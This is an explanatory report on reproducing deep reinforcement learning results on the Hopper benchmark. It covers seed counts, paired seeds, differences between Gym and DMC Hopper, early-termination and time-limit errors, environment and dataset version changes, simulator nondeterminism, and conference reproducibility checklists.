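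Users who need only one good robot can keep the best of several runs, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that "train N times and keep the best" is a different algorithm, and that N runs give only one result for it. To measure its performance with N = 8 on Hopper, a researcher would have to train several sets of eight robots and average the best score from each set.

### Paired seeds

Researchers may need fewer runs if they give both algorithms the same seeds and compare the scores seed by seed. If a seed produces favourable initial weights for both, subtracting one score from the other cancels that shared advantage. Patterson and colleagues recommend the paired t-test for this reason.

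Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, examined when pairing helps. With n seeds, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the scores that share a seed. When the standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − ρ. The 86 runs per algorithm in the Hopper example would fall to 43 at a correlation of 0.5 and to about 9 at 0.9, or slightly more with an allowance for the small sample. A negative correlation would raise the number.

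Sharma tested pairing in a simulated economy with 100 households, where a learned government policy set taxes. One version of the policy could also pay a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for economic output and wealth inequality. In one set of 44 runs, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by an estimated 0.039. The paired interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval, −0.097 to 0.018, included zero.

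Such high correlations seem unlikely between very different algorithms on Hopper. The robot's starting position varies only slightly, so giving both algorithms the same one removes little variation, and TRPO and DDPG use their random numbers in different ways. Even a single algorithm may give different results when rerun with the same seed. When Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds on Atari, the two sets of scores were barely correlated, because GPUs introduce randomness that the seed does not control. Pairing is more promising for two versions of the same program, such as PPO with and without reward scaling, which can start from identical weights.

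Sharma describes pairing as losing nothing when the correlation is zero, but with few runs it slightly reduces statistical power. A paired test on five seeds uses only five differences, so its t-statistic must exceed 2.78 for significance at the 5 per cent level, compared with 2.31 for an unpaired test on the same ten runs. Henderson and colleagues used the same five seeds throughout but sorted the scores and applied unpaired tests. Researchers who use the same seeds for both algorithms can calculate the correlation from their own results, though five pairs give only a rough estimate. They should choose between the tests before looking at the p-values, since picking the smaller one afterwards would increase false positives.

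### The cost of more runs

The usual objection to so many runs is that they take too much computing time, which is a serious problem on Atari. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five standard runs on each of about 50 games take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. Their own study used much shorter training but still took about 2,400 to 3,600 days. They therefore looked for methods that make better use of a few runs.

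Hopper needs much less computing. Training two algorithms 86 times each for a million steps takes 172 million steps, fewer than the 200 million in a single TRPO run on the 2015 hopper. Mania and colleagues trained ARS with 100 seeds, and Engstrom and colleagues averaged results over at least 80 trained agents for each program. The computing required is therefore a weak excuse for comparing two algorithms on Hopper with only five runs.

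The objection is stronger for a typical paper, which covers several algorithms and tasks. Five algorithms on six tasks with 86 runs each would need 2,580 runs, before any tuning. Pooling the tasks, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, reduces this number, but the result describes average performance across the tasks and cannot show which algorithm is better on Hopper.

Patterson and colleagues suggest choosing a question that fits the budget. They distinguish demonstrating that something is possible from making a scientific comparison. One successful run can show that an algorithm can make Hopper hop, but not that it does so more reliably than another. They also propose a way to save runs during tuning. Researchers train the algorithm about ten times with each setting, repeatedly resample those runs, and pick the best setting in each resample. The spread of the winning scores then reflects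 the uncertainty about which setting is best, which a large final test of one chosen setting would leave out.

Researchers who can do only a few runs can still help others by publishing the score of each run, as Agarwal and colleagues urge. If seventeen groups each ran the same code five times on the same version of Hopper, they would together have 85 runs, almost enough to detect the 300-point difference that no group could reliably detect alone.

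## Two Hopper environments that rank algorithms differently

With enough runs, researchers can establish which of two algorithms scores higher on one version of Hopper, but they usually want to know something broader, such as which one learns to control legged robots better. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested whether results carry over even between two versions of Hopper. They trained the same algorithms on Gym Hopper and DMC Hopper and found that the ranking changed.

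### How DMC Hopper works

Gym Hopper resembles the robot in the TRPO paper, while DMC Hopper comes from the DDPG paper. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, wrote that their collection had equivalents of all the Gym robots except Ant. The two hoppers nevertheless differ in many details:

| | Gym Hopper | DMC Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | 3 | 4, with an extra joint in the upper body |
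| Observations | 11 | 15, including contact readings from the foot |
| Starting position | Upright, with tiny variations | Any angle, with random joint positions |
| Reward per step | Survival bonus plus forward speed | Between 0 and 1 |
| After a fall | The episode ends | The episode continues to step 1,000 |
| Length of a step | 0.008 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

Tassa and colleagues varied the starting states in all their tasks so that policies could not succeed by memorising one sequence of movements. A fixed rhythm like Raffin and colleagues' open-loop policy would therefore help little on DMC Hopper. The robot also has to get up from the ground, as the 2011 hopper could, before it can hop.

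The suite builds its rewards from a function called tolerance, which returns 1 when a quantity is within a desired range and a smaller number, down to 0, when it is outside. DMC Hopper multiplies one such term for height by another for speed:

r = H × min(max(v / 2, 0), 1)

H is 1 if the torso is between 0.6 and 2 metres above the foot and 0 otherwise, and v is the forward speed in metres per second. The minimum height of 0.6 and the target speed of 2 also appear in ManiSkill's *mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.hopper*, a copy of the task for another simulator. Since the reward never exceeds 1, the highest possible return is 1,000.

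The table applies both scoring rules to the same behaviour. It assumes that the robot starts upright, moves at a steady speed, keeps its torso high enough until it falls, and never gets up again.

| Behaviour | Gym return | DMC return |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1,000 | 0 |
| Lunges at 1.5 m/s and falls at step 100 | 250 | 75 |
| Hops at 2.8 m/s and falls at step 300 | 1,140 | 300 |
| Hops at 1 m/s throughout | 2,000 | 500 |
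| Hops at 2 m/s throughout | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Hops at 2.8 m/s throughout | 3,800 | 1,000 |

Standing still earns more than a lunge on Gym Hopper but less than a lunge on DMC Hopper, so the DMC reward does not encourage an algorithm to keep the robot standing still. But on DMC Hopper, a robot lying on the ground earns nothing for the rest of the episode, and an untrained robot spends most of its time on the ground. Voelcker and colleagues point out that this makes the reward effectively sparser, because early training contains few rewarded steps.

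### Four algorithms on three environments

Voelcker and colleagues tested SAC and three other algorithms:

- Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) trains neural networks to predict the next state and reward. It uses them to generate synthetic experience, then trains SAC on a mixture of real and synthetic data.
- Aligned latent models (ALM) also learns to predict what happens next, but it does so in a compressed representation of the robot's state.
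- Diversity is all you need (DIAYN) ignores the task's reward and tries to learn a set of clearly different behaviours, called skills.

Voelcker and colleagues ran SAC, MBPO and ALM on Gym Hopper, on DMC Hopper, and on a modified Gym Hopper without early termination. The papers that introduced these algorithms had all tested them on the Gym version. Voelcker and colleagues kept each algorithm's hyperparameters the same across all three environments. The learning curves show averages over 30 runs, with 95 per cent bootstrap intervals.

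| Algorithm | Gym Hopper | Gym Hopper without termination | DMC Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solves the task | Similar return | Struggles |
| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggles | Earns no reward |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | Similar return | Earns no reward |

The Gym results suggest that learning a predictive model helps, or at least does no harm, while the DMC results suggest that it hurts. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because there were 30 runs and the model-based algorithms earned no reward. SAC's results on DMC Hopper were modest, but even the recent algorithms that Voelcker and colleagues cite reached at most about 500 points, which corresponds to hopping steadily at 1 m/s.

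The modified Gym task tests whether early termination explains the change. Early termination does not explain why ALM received no reward on DMC, since ALM learned to hop on Gym without it. It might explain the change for MBPO, since removing termination was enough to make MBPO struggle on Gym. Voelcker and colleagues do not specify whether a fallen robot kept receiving the survival bonus in the modified task. If it did, lying on the ground would have been rewarded as much as standing, which could have added to MBPO's difficulties.

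DIAYN was evaluated by looking at its skills. It trains a policy to perform a set of skills, 20 in this case, while a second network predicts from the robot's state which skill the policy is using. The policy gets a higher reward when the predictions are correct. The original DIAYN paper had shown a variety of hopping and jumping movements on Gym Hopper. On DMC Hopper, the robot usually moved into a distinctive pose within 50 to 100 steps and then stayed there.

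DIAYN rewards skills that are easy to tell apart, and static poses such as lying on the back and lying on the front meet that goal well. Gym Hopper ends the episode when the torso tilts more than 11 degrees, which rules out both poses and probably leaves too few distinct static poses for 20 skills. "Diversity Is All You Need", which introduced DIAYN, could therefore present moving skills as a result of the algorithm when they also depended on the environment's termination rule.

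The DIAYN evidence is weaker than the rest. Voelcker and colleagues compared their own implementation on DMC with the original researchers' videos from Gym, so differences between the two implementations could have contributed to the contrast in results. They also show eight skills from a single run.

### How early termination affects learning

Early termination changes the data an algorithm learns from. Suppose an untrained robot falls after 50 steps and cannot get up. With early termination, 1,000 training steps contain 20 attempts at staying upright, while without it they contain one attempt followed by 950 steps on the ground. This could be especially harmful for MBPO, which generates synthetic experience starting from stored states, because 95 per cent of those states would show a fallen robot.

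Termination also greatly increases the reward lost in a fall. When a fall ends the episode, the robot loses all its expected discounted future reward, about 380 points for a fast hopper on Gym, whereas a robot that can get up and continue the episode loses only the reward it would have earned in the meantime.

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) shows how the penalty for falling can change behaviour. It converted Hopper and four other MuJoCo tasks into tasks that never end, where a fall subtracts 10 points and resets the robot. A good hopper scores 3.8 points per step, so it recovers the penalty in three steps, though it also has to regain its speed. In most cases, policies trained this way earned more reward per step than policies trained on ordinary episodes, but they also needed more resets, apparently because the 10-point penalty made some extra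 falls worthwhile.

### When a program treats the time limit as a fall

OpenAI's PPO code treats truncation as if the robot had fallen. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains how this mistake affects learning.

After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, a simple algorithm moves its value function V for the previous state towards a target y:

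- y = r, if the robot fell
- y = r + 0.99 × V(s′), if it did not

If a robot hops steadily on Gym Hopper and earns 3.8 points per step, its true value with a discount factor of 0.99 is 3.8 / (1 − 0.99) = 380. At the time limit, the correct target is 3.8 + 0.99 × 380 = 380, but a program that treats truncation as a fall uses 3.8.

The policy's observations do not include the time, so the same posture in the middle of a hop can have a target of 380 at step 500 and 3.8 at step 1,000. If the robot passes through similar postures throughout the episode, about one update in T has the wrong target, where T is the time limit. The estimate then settles where

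V = 3.8 + 0.99 × (1 − 1/T) × V

| Time limit T | Estimated value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 346 | −9% |
| 300 steps | 286 | −25% |
| 200 steps | 254 | −33% |

The individual errors are much larger than these averages. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the last action of a successful episode gets a target of 3.8 when the algorithm's estimate was 346. The algorithm then makes that action less likely in future because the result appears to be 342 points worse than estimated, even though the robot was hopping well. A robot that always falls early never reaches the time limit, so the bias grows as the policy improves. Pardo and colleagues observed that standard PPO often learned well at first and then levelled off, which they attributed partly to good policies reaching the time limit more often.

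The table may also explain why Andrychowicz and colleagues found that correct handling made no difference with a limit of 1,000 steps. At that length, the average error is small and wrong targets are rare.

The right correction depends on the goal. If the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the robot's observations. On a Hopper task limited to 300 steps, PPO then learned to leap forward just before the end. The leap gains distance, and the episode ends before the resulting fall can reduce the reward.

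If the robot is meant to hop indefinitely, the algorithm should instead add the estimated value of the last state when an episode reaches the time limit. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO this way on Hopper episodes of 300 steps (their introduction gives 200) and compared it with standard PPO over ten seeds. The corrected version performed much better, and the robot it trained could hop for at least a million steps, or more than two hours of simulated time.

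DMC Hopper has no terminal states, so every episode ends in truncation. Tassa and colleagues made the environment return a discount of 1 at the last step to indicate that future rewards still count. A program that treats the last step as terminal will use a wrong target in every episode. Voelcker and colleagues chose implementations that already handled early termination correctly, so this error is unlikely to explain their results.

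### Whether the settings or the tasks were to blame

All the hyperparameters in the comparison came from the original papers or their reference code, and the algorithms had all been developed on Gym, so MBPO and ALM might have succeeded on DMC Hopper with different settings. Voelcker and colleagues report that moderate tuning did not make either algorithm perform well there, but they do not say how many settings they tried.

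Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran a much more thorough search, testing MBPO with 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs on two DMC tasks, one of which required the hopper only to stand. They varied the predictive networks' size, training frequency and learning rate, and the amount of synthetic data the networks produced. No combination worked consistently. In one set of runs on the standing task, the best MBPO policy briefly reached 93 points before collapsing, while SAC averaged 300 after the same 50,000 steps.

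The original comparison also gave MBPO less time to discover how to hop, because Voelcker and colleagues followed MBPO's creators in training it for far fewer steps than the other algorithms. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil gave MBPO and SAC the same 500,000 steps on the hardest DMC tasks, and MBPO still failed.

One can also object that the two hoppers are different tasks. In addition to the differences in the earlier table, Gym Hopper's joints have more damping, which steadies its movements, and Gym simulates the physics in smaller, more accurate steps. Voelcker and colleagues accept that these differences might make the different results unsurprising. But they argue that an algorithm advertised as general should not be so sensitive to an extra joint or a different reward scale when the robot and goal are so similar.

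Gym Hopper and DMC Hopper have slightly different goals. DMC Hopper also requires the robot to get up, and it gives no extra reward for exceeding 2 m/s. An algorithm that fails on DMC Hopper may still be good at hopping, since the robot may have failed to stand up. But if the same algorithm succeeds on Gym Hopper, the failure does show that success on Gym Hopper is poor evidence of success on a similar-looking task.

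Voelcker and colleagues note that TD-MPC2, another model-based algorithm, performs strongly on DMC Hopper, so their results do not show that model-based algorithms in general fail without early termination. They left TD-MPC2 out of their experiment because running it on Gym could have required substantial changes to its code. Their study therefore tested only whether success on Gym carries over to DMC. An equally thorough study of algorithms developed on DMC might find failures on Gym.

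### Results on both suites since 2024

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil showed that the problem went beyond Hopper. They compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and 15 DMC tasks, with six runs each. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all the Gym tasks, but on six of the DMC tasks it did no better than an untrained policy. ALM showed a similar pattern. MBPO did learn DMC's two-legged walker, which also has no early termination, so the lack of early termination does not always prevent it from learning.

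On the DMC hopper tasks, the error of MBPO's predictions settled above 100 per cent. This figure is the size of the error divided by the size of the correct answer, so a model that always predicted zero would have scored exactly 100 per cent. The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which made every prediction correct. MBPO improved but still did not match SAC on the hopper tasks, so bad predictions were only part of the problem.

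They concluded in 2024 that existing techniques could not close the gap. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) then closed most of it by rescaling all the quantities in MBPO's model to similar ranges and making the model predict the next state directly instead of the change from the current one. The original model had learned to predict state and reward together without adjusting for their different scales, so on a DMC humanoid task it could reduce its total error while barely fitting the reward. It predicted rewards near zero even when the real ones were much higher. Since 95 per cent of MBPO's training data was synthetic, the policy received little signal for improving.

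With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven DMC tasks tested and kept its good results on Gym. The two exceptions were hopping and standing with DMC's hopper. This hopper's contact readings jump abruptly when the foot lands, and the bell-shaped distributions that the model predicts fit such jumps poorly. When the researchers removed these readings, the corrected MBPO matched SAC at standing but not at hopping. Gym Hopper has no contact readings, so MBPO's developers could not have noticed this weakness there.

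The best algorithm can depend on the suite even when no method fails completely. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced MR.Q and tested it on 118 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. MR.Q scored highest on DMC, but on Gym it came slightly behind TD7, a successor to TD3.

Those suites differ in many ways, but *GeMPO* (2026) changed only the shape of the reward on two DMC tasks, a running cheetah and a running walker. It compared two versions of a method that gives extra weight to actions with higher estimated returns. Squared weights did better when the reward rose gently with speed, and linear weights when it rose steeply. Each result averages only five runs, but the experiment suggests that a different reward formula can change a ranking even when the robot and the physics stay the same.

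### What a benchmark is supposed to represent

Voelcker and colleagues distinguish a benchmark from a simulator built for a particular engineering job. An engineer who needs a controller for a certain robot can tune an algorithm to a simulation of that robot, and it does not matter whether the algorithm works elsewhere. Nobody needs a controller for Hopper, so a high score is useful only as evidence that the algorithm would also work on other tasks.

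They propose that, at a minimum, an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should also do well on other environments with similar objectives. The two Hopper environments do not meet this requirement for MBPO and ALM. By contrast, researchers who collected a new test set for the ImageNet image recognition benchmark found that algorithms largely kept their ranking.

MBPO shows that a reproducible result can fail to hold on other tasks. By late 2024, other papers had cited it about 1,000 times. Independent researchers had reproduced its Gym results, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did so again with their own code, but they found only two earlier studies that had tested it on DMC. The computing time required may have discouraged such tests. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimated that running the original program six times on each of six DMC tasks would have taken over 100 days on a graphics processor,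 compared with about four days for their faster version.

Testing on both suites makes such failures easier to find. *Repetition as Reinforcement* (2026), for example, includes Gym's Hopper-v4 alongside DMC tasks. But an average over many tasks can still hide a complete failure on one. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil therefore want researchers to record which task features, such as rewards on a much smaller scale than the state or sensor readings that jump abruptly, cause which algorithms to fail.

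Voelcker and colleagues similarly argue that labels like "legged robot" give too little information about what a task tests. They want researchers to measure properties that can be compared across tasks, such as the "effective horizon", which measures how difficult exploration is. They also ask researchers to explain how the chosen environment affects the algorithm. For DIAYN on Gym Hopper, such an explanation would have to mention that the episode ends when the robot lies down.

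## Changes between versions of the environment and its datasets

OpenAI and later the Farama Foundation released six numbered versions of Gym Hopper, and published scores come from nearly all of them. For example, Islam and colleagues called their task Hopper-v1, while Raffin and colleagues used Hopper-v4 and Li and colleagues used Hopper-v5. Researchers have also made datasets from recordings of simulated hoppers, and these have their own version numbers and scoring scale.

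### Six versions of Gym Hopper

The dates below come from the Farama Foundation's announcement of version 5 and from the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

| Version | Released | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 2016 | Original version |
| v1 | Shortly after v0 | Fixed configuration errors and raised the time limit to 1,000 steps |
| v2 | 2018 | Moved to a newer release of mujoco-py, the software that connected Python to MuJoCo |
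| v3 | 2018 | Let users adjust the reward, the starting positions and the termination rule |
| v4 | 2022 | Replaced mujoco-py with DeepMind's own Python module |
| v5 | October 2024 | Corrected several errors and let users load any robot model |

The longer time limit in v1 changed the scores most directly, so scores from v0 are not comparable with later ones.

Since v3, the version number has not fully identified the task, because two researchers can both use Hopper-v3 with different rewards. Version 5 also lets users change how long each action lasts. If a user doubles that time to 0.016 seconds, a robot that hops at 2.8 m/s throughout an episode still scores about 3,800, but it has to stay upright for 16 seconds instead of 8.

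Version 4 apparently removed only one way to modify the environment, loading a modified robot, which v5 restored. The Farama Foundation writes that v4 removed the ability to modify the environment slightly, but its older documentation includes an example of Hopper-v4 with an effort penalty 100 times the default.

Older versions are becoming harder to run. Gym has had no updates since October 2022, according to *Gymnasium*, so v5 is available only in its successor. In June 2025 the Farama Foundation moved v2 and v3 to a separate package because nobody maintained mujoco-py any longer. Gymnasium no longer includes v0 or v1. Even a supported version can break when MuJoCo changes. In July 2023, *Hopper "global" XML error* (rickstaa, 2023) reported that Hopper-v4 would not start. The file describing the robot used global coordinates, which the latest MuJoCo no longer accepted.

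### The survival bonus error

Before v5, the code decided whether to pay the survival bonus with this rule:

bonus = 1 if the robot is healthy *or* early termination is switched on, otherwise 0

The blog post *2020 01 12 Mujoco* reproduces the Hopper-v3 code, which gives a bonus at each step if the robot is "healthy" (not counted as fallen) or if early termination is on. Early termination is on by default, so the environment gives the bonus at every step, even when the robot is unhealthy.

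With early termination, an episode ends at its first unhealthy step. The error therefore changed an episode's total reward by just one point, and only in episodes that ended with the robot counting as fallen.

| Behaviour | Return before v5, about | Return in v5, about |
|---|---|---|
| Falls at step 20 without moving forward | 20 | 19 |
| Lunges at 1.5 m/s and falls at step 100 | 250 | 249 |
| Hops at 2.8 m/s and falls at step 300 | 1,140 | 1,139 |
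| Hops at 2.8 m/s throughout | 3,800 | 3,800 |

The Farama Foundation writes that the correction results in faster learning, but its announcement gives no figure. For a trained policy, the effect should be tiny. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still earns a discounted total of 100 points, so a robot that fell from standing used to lose 99 points and now loses 100. The correction could matter more at the start of training, when an algorithm's estimates of future reward are still close to zero. At that stage, the old rule made a step that ended in a fall look as good as one that kept the robot standing, while the new rule makes the fall look worse immediately.

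The error becomes much larger if a researcher disables early termination by ignoring the signal that the episode has ended. The old code then keeps adding the bonus after the robot falls, because it still runs as though early termination were on. A robot that falls at step 50 and then lies still gets about 1,000 points over a full episode, as many as one that stays standing. If the researcher instead uses the setting that v3 introduced, the old code stops adding the bonus after the fall, and the same robot gets about 50. Whether fallen robots kept getting the bonus in Voelcker and colleagues' test without early termination depends on which method they used.

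Older documentation described the bonus as a reward for being healthy, which was the intended rule but not the one in the code. Rebuilding Hopper from the documentation would therefore have produced a slightly different task from copying the code. *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*, from the separate reinforcement learning library MushroomRL, still contains the old rule. That version also rewards the torso's speed at one instant, whereas Gym uses the average speed over the whole step.

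### Errors in the other robots

Version 5 also corrected Walker2d's right foot, raising its friction coefficient from 0.9 to 1.9 to match the left foot. A policy trained on the old robot may have learned to rely on the left foot, which had more grip.

Another correction restored a penalty for contact forces that had always been zero. In the GitHub discussion *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, pratikac reported that the last 84 of Ant's 111 observations were always zero, although the robot was touching the ground. Other users found the same problem in Humanoid and traced it to MuJoCo 2.0. Ant-v2's observations and rewards therefore depended on which release of MuJoCo was installed. Hopper was not affected because neither its observations nor its reward include contact forces.

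One participant asked whether published results from these environments could still be trusted. Another replied that comparing scores across MuJoCo releases was pointless, but that comparisons between methods within one release were as valid as any others. The first participant still worried that two algorithms might rank differently under MuJoCo 2.0 than under MuJoCo 1.5.

Pusher, a task in which a robot arm moves a block, had a similar problem with MuJoCo 3. The robot file made the block lighter than air, which caused no obvious trouble until the new simulator changed how the block behaved. The Farama Foundation blocked Pusher-v4 from running with MuJoCo 3 and corrected the block in v5.

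### Why the same seed can give different results

Two runs with the same seed produce identical results only if their arithmetic is identical. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

According to MuJoCo's documentation, a simulation repeats exactly only within a single version of the engine. A new release may do the same calculation in a different order, for example to run faster. MuJoCo's *Simulation* explains that the resulting small differences often grow exponentially. Contact makes this worse, since a foot that lands slightly earlier receives a different push from the ground.

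Suppose two simulations start with the robot's position differing by 10⁻¹⁶ metres and, purely for illustration, that the difference doubles every ten steps. It would reach a centimetre after about 465 steps, less than half an episode. A trained policy that hops steadily can correct such a deviation and may score almost the same. During training, however, the two simulations produce different data and therefore different updates, so the runs can end with quite different policies.

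Results can also depend on hardware. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, which covers a robot simulator with a different physics engine, warns that rounding can make results vary between machines. The MuJoCo Playground developers report that, on Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 graphics cards, the software by default multiplies matrices in a format with about three significant digits instead of seven, which can make training less stable. One setting restores the higher precision.

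Parallel computation also makes results vary, because a graphics processor may add numbers in whatever order its threads finish. This probably explains why Agarwal and colleagues could not repeat their Atari scores by reusing the seeds.

A seed can determine the whole result if researchers have enough control over the software. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) used PPO to train a simulated drone to hover in Gazebo, a robotics simulator. Researchers often run Gazebo and the learning algorithm as separate programs that exchange messages. The messages can arrive late, so the number of physics steps before an action takes effect can vary. Haridevan and colleagues put the simulator and the algorithm in one program, so each action took effect at the next physics update.

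They trained the drone five times with the same seed, for 500,000 steps each, using eight parallel simulations. All five runs ended with a score of 18.43, and their network weights were identical at every checkpoint. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. All ten runs used the same hardware, so the experiment does not show whether another computer would have produced the same weights.

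Exact repetition makes it much easier to find a bug, but a comparison between algorithms still needs many different seeds.

### Recorded hoppers in D4RL

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed recording of someone else's attempts and cannot try anything itself. *D4RL* (2020) introduced a widely used collection of such recordings. *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its five types of Hopper data:

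- **Random** data come from a policy that acts at random.
- **Medium** data are a million steps from a policy trained with SAC and stopped early.
- **Medium-replay** data are the experience that the algorithm stored while training up to the medium level.
- **Expert** data come from a fully trained policy.
- **Medium-expert** data are half medium and half expert.

Researchers train on one of these sets, run the resulting policy in the simulator, and convert its return to a normalised score:

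score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 matches the random policy's return, and 100 matches the expert's. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that all types of Hopper data share the same two reference values. A score of 50 therefore represents the same return whether the algorithm learned from random or expert data.

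The expert return for Hopper is 3,234. The random return is close to zero, because a robot that acts at random falls almost immediately. In the D4RL experiments, the best method on the medium data had an average return of 2,557. Treating the random return as exactly zero gives

100 × 2,557 / 3,234 = 79

If the random return were 20 points higher or lower, the answer would still round to 79.

One normalised point equals about 32 points of return on Hopper but over 120 on HalfCheetah, where the expert return is 12,135. The 300-point difference used earlier to calculate the number of runs is about 9 normalised points on Hopper.

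Policies can also outperform the expert, whose return corresponds to about 2.2 m/s over a full episode. Gym's reward threshold of 3,800 would be a normalised score of about 117. On the medium-expert data, one method in the D4RL experiments averaged a return of 3,621, or about 112 normalised. Other methods failed almost completely on the same dataset, the worst with an average return of 5. These averages come from only three seeds, too few to rank the methods that scored well.

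Dataset versions also cause confusion because they are separate from environment versions. According to *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), D4RL uses Gym's v2 environments, so its "v0" recordings do not come from Hopper-v0.

*Value Memory Graph* (2022) used D4RL's recordings of mazes, a kitchen and a robotic hand. It reports that the newer versions of these datasets contain the same movements but correct errors in the accompanying information, such as episodes marked as ending at the wrong step. This does not establish that Hopper's versions all have the same movements.

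If a Hopper dataset marked a successful hop as the end of an episode, an algorithm could greatly underestimate the hop's value, the same error caused by treating the time limit as a fall. Two algorithms trained on the corrected and uncorrected versions would therefore learn from different data, even if every movement were identical.

D4RL remains in use. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports normalised scores on its medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data. The paper credits its picture of the robots to Tassa and colleagues' 2018 paper on the DeepMind Control Suite, although the data was recorded in Gym.

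### Minari's newer recordings

Minari, a collection from the Farama Foundation, includes new recordings made with Hopper-v5. The foundation's *MuJoCo Hopper* page lists three sets, called simple, medium and expert. Researchers who want to train on the current version can use these instead of D4RL's recordings, but they are not copies of the D4RL data.

| | Simple | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| SAC training | 1 million steps | 25 million steps |
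| Recorded steps | 999,206 | 999,164 |
| Episodes | 1,952 | 1,086 |
| Average length | 512 steps | 920 steps |

These figures come from the Farama Foundation's *Simple* and *Expert* pages. The simple policy hops slowly and stays "mostly upright", while the expert hops very fast. At least 86 of the expert's 1,086 episodes ended before the time limit, since a million steps can contain at most 1,000 full episodes.

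Each recording also stores the environment's version and settings, and a single command rebuilds the environment from them. This removes much of the uncertainty about which Hopper environment produced the data.

But Minari's Hopper data lack the reference values needed for normalised scores. Cordioli was trying to reproduce published results and reported an error when calculating a normalised score for the medium set, in *Missing min and max scores in mujoco dataset for normalized score*. Researchers could choose their own reference values, but the scores would then depend on that choice. With an expert return of 3,800 instead of D4RL's 3,234, the policy with a return of 2,557 would score 67 instead of 79.

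Converting Minari returns with D4RL's reference values would put them on a familiar scale, and the corrected survival bonus would barely affect the conversion. The training data would still differ, however. An algorithm might score higher on Minari's medium dataset than on D4RL's only because the robot hopped better in the recorded data.

### Which scores can share a table

The safest way to compare algorithms is to rerun all of them with the same environment version, settings and MuJoCo release. When researchers must rely on published scores, the combinations below carry different risks.

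| Scores | Same table? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-v0 and any later version | No | The time limit changed |
| Hopper-v1 to v4, default settings | With caution | The robot and scoring are essentially the same, but the simulator changed |
| Hopper-v4 and v5, default settings | With caution | A fall changes the score by only one point, but learning may differ |
| Default and modified settings | No | The reward or rules may differ |
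| Gym Hopper and DMC Hopper | No | The robots, rewards and termination rules differ |
| D4RL returns and normalised scores | After conversion | Both must come from the same dataset type and version |
| D4RL medium and Minari medium | No | The algorithms learned from different recordings |
| Offline and ordinary training | Only in separate groups | An offline algorithm cannot collect new experience |

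## Reporting rules adopted since 2018 and what papers do now

Readers can spot selected seeds, badly tuned baselines or an outdated environment only if researchers disclose them. Machine learning conferences therefore began asking authors for more details about their experiments, and programmers built shared tools that record many of those details automatically. Joelle Pineau, a co-author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, helped lead the conferences' effort.

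### Students repeat published experiments

The first reproducibility challenge took place in 2018 at the conference ICLR. Every paper submitted to ICLR is public during review, so students could choose one, try to reproduce its results as a course project, and question the authors online. NeurIPS, the conference formerly called NIPS, ran its own challenge in 2019. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, give these figures:

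| Conference | Papers submitted | Papers chosen by participants | Institutions | Reports reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 981 | 123 | 31 | not available |
| ICLR 2019 | 1,591 | 90 | 35 | 26 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 6,743 | 173 | 73 | 84 |

NeurIPS limited its challenge to the roughly 1,420 papers it had accepted, and participants took on about one in eight of them. Participants chose the papers themselves, so the results cannot show what share of all papers is reproducible. The organisers gave no paper a reproducibility score because most attempts had confirmed some claims but not others, and a single number would hide those differences.

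Edward Raff, whom Pineau and colleagues cite, tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers and succeeded with 63.5 per cent of them. His success rate was 85 per cent when the original authors helped and 4 per cent when they did not reply. Such a large gap suggests that many papers left out necessary information, though authors who trusted their results may also have been more willing to help.

### What the checklist covers

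Pineau's checklist was meant to bring out this missing information. NeurIPS tried it in January 2019 and made it compulsory for papers submitted that May. Authors marked each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Several items correspond to problems that researchers had found on Hopper:

| Checklist item | Problem on Hopper that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact number of evaluation runs | An average based on only three runs |
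| Explanation of any excluded data | Failed runs missing from the average |
| Clearly defined error bars | A ± for episodes that looks like a ± for training runs |
| Range of hyperparameters tried, and how the authors chose among them | Careful tuning of the new algorithm only |
| Link to the code, with all its dependencies | Unmentioned additions such as reward scaling, or an old MuJoCo release |

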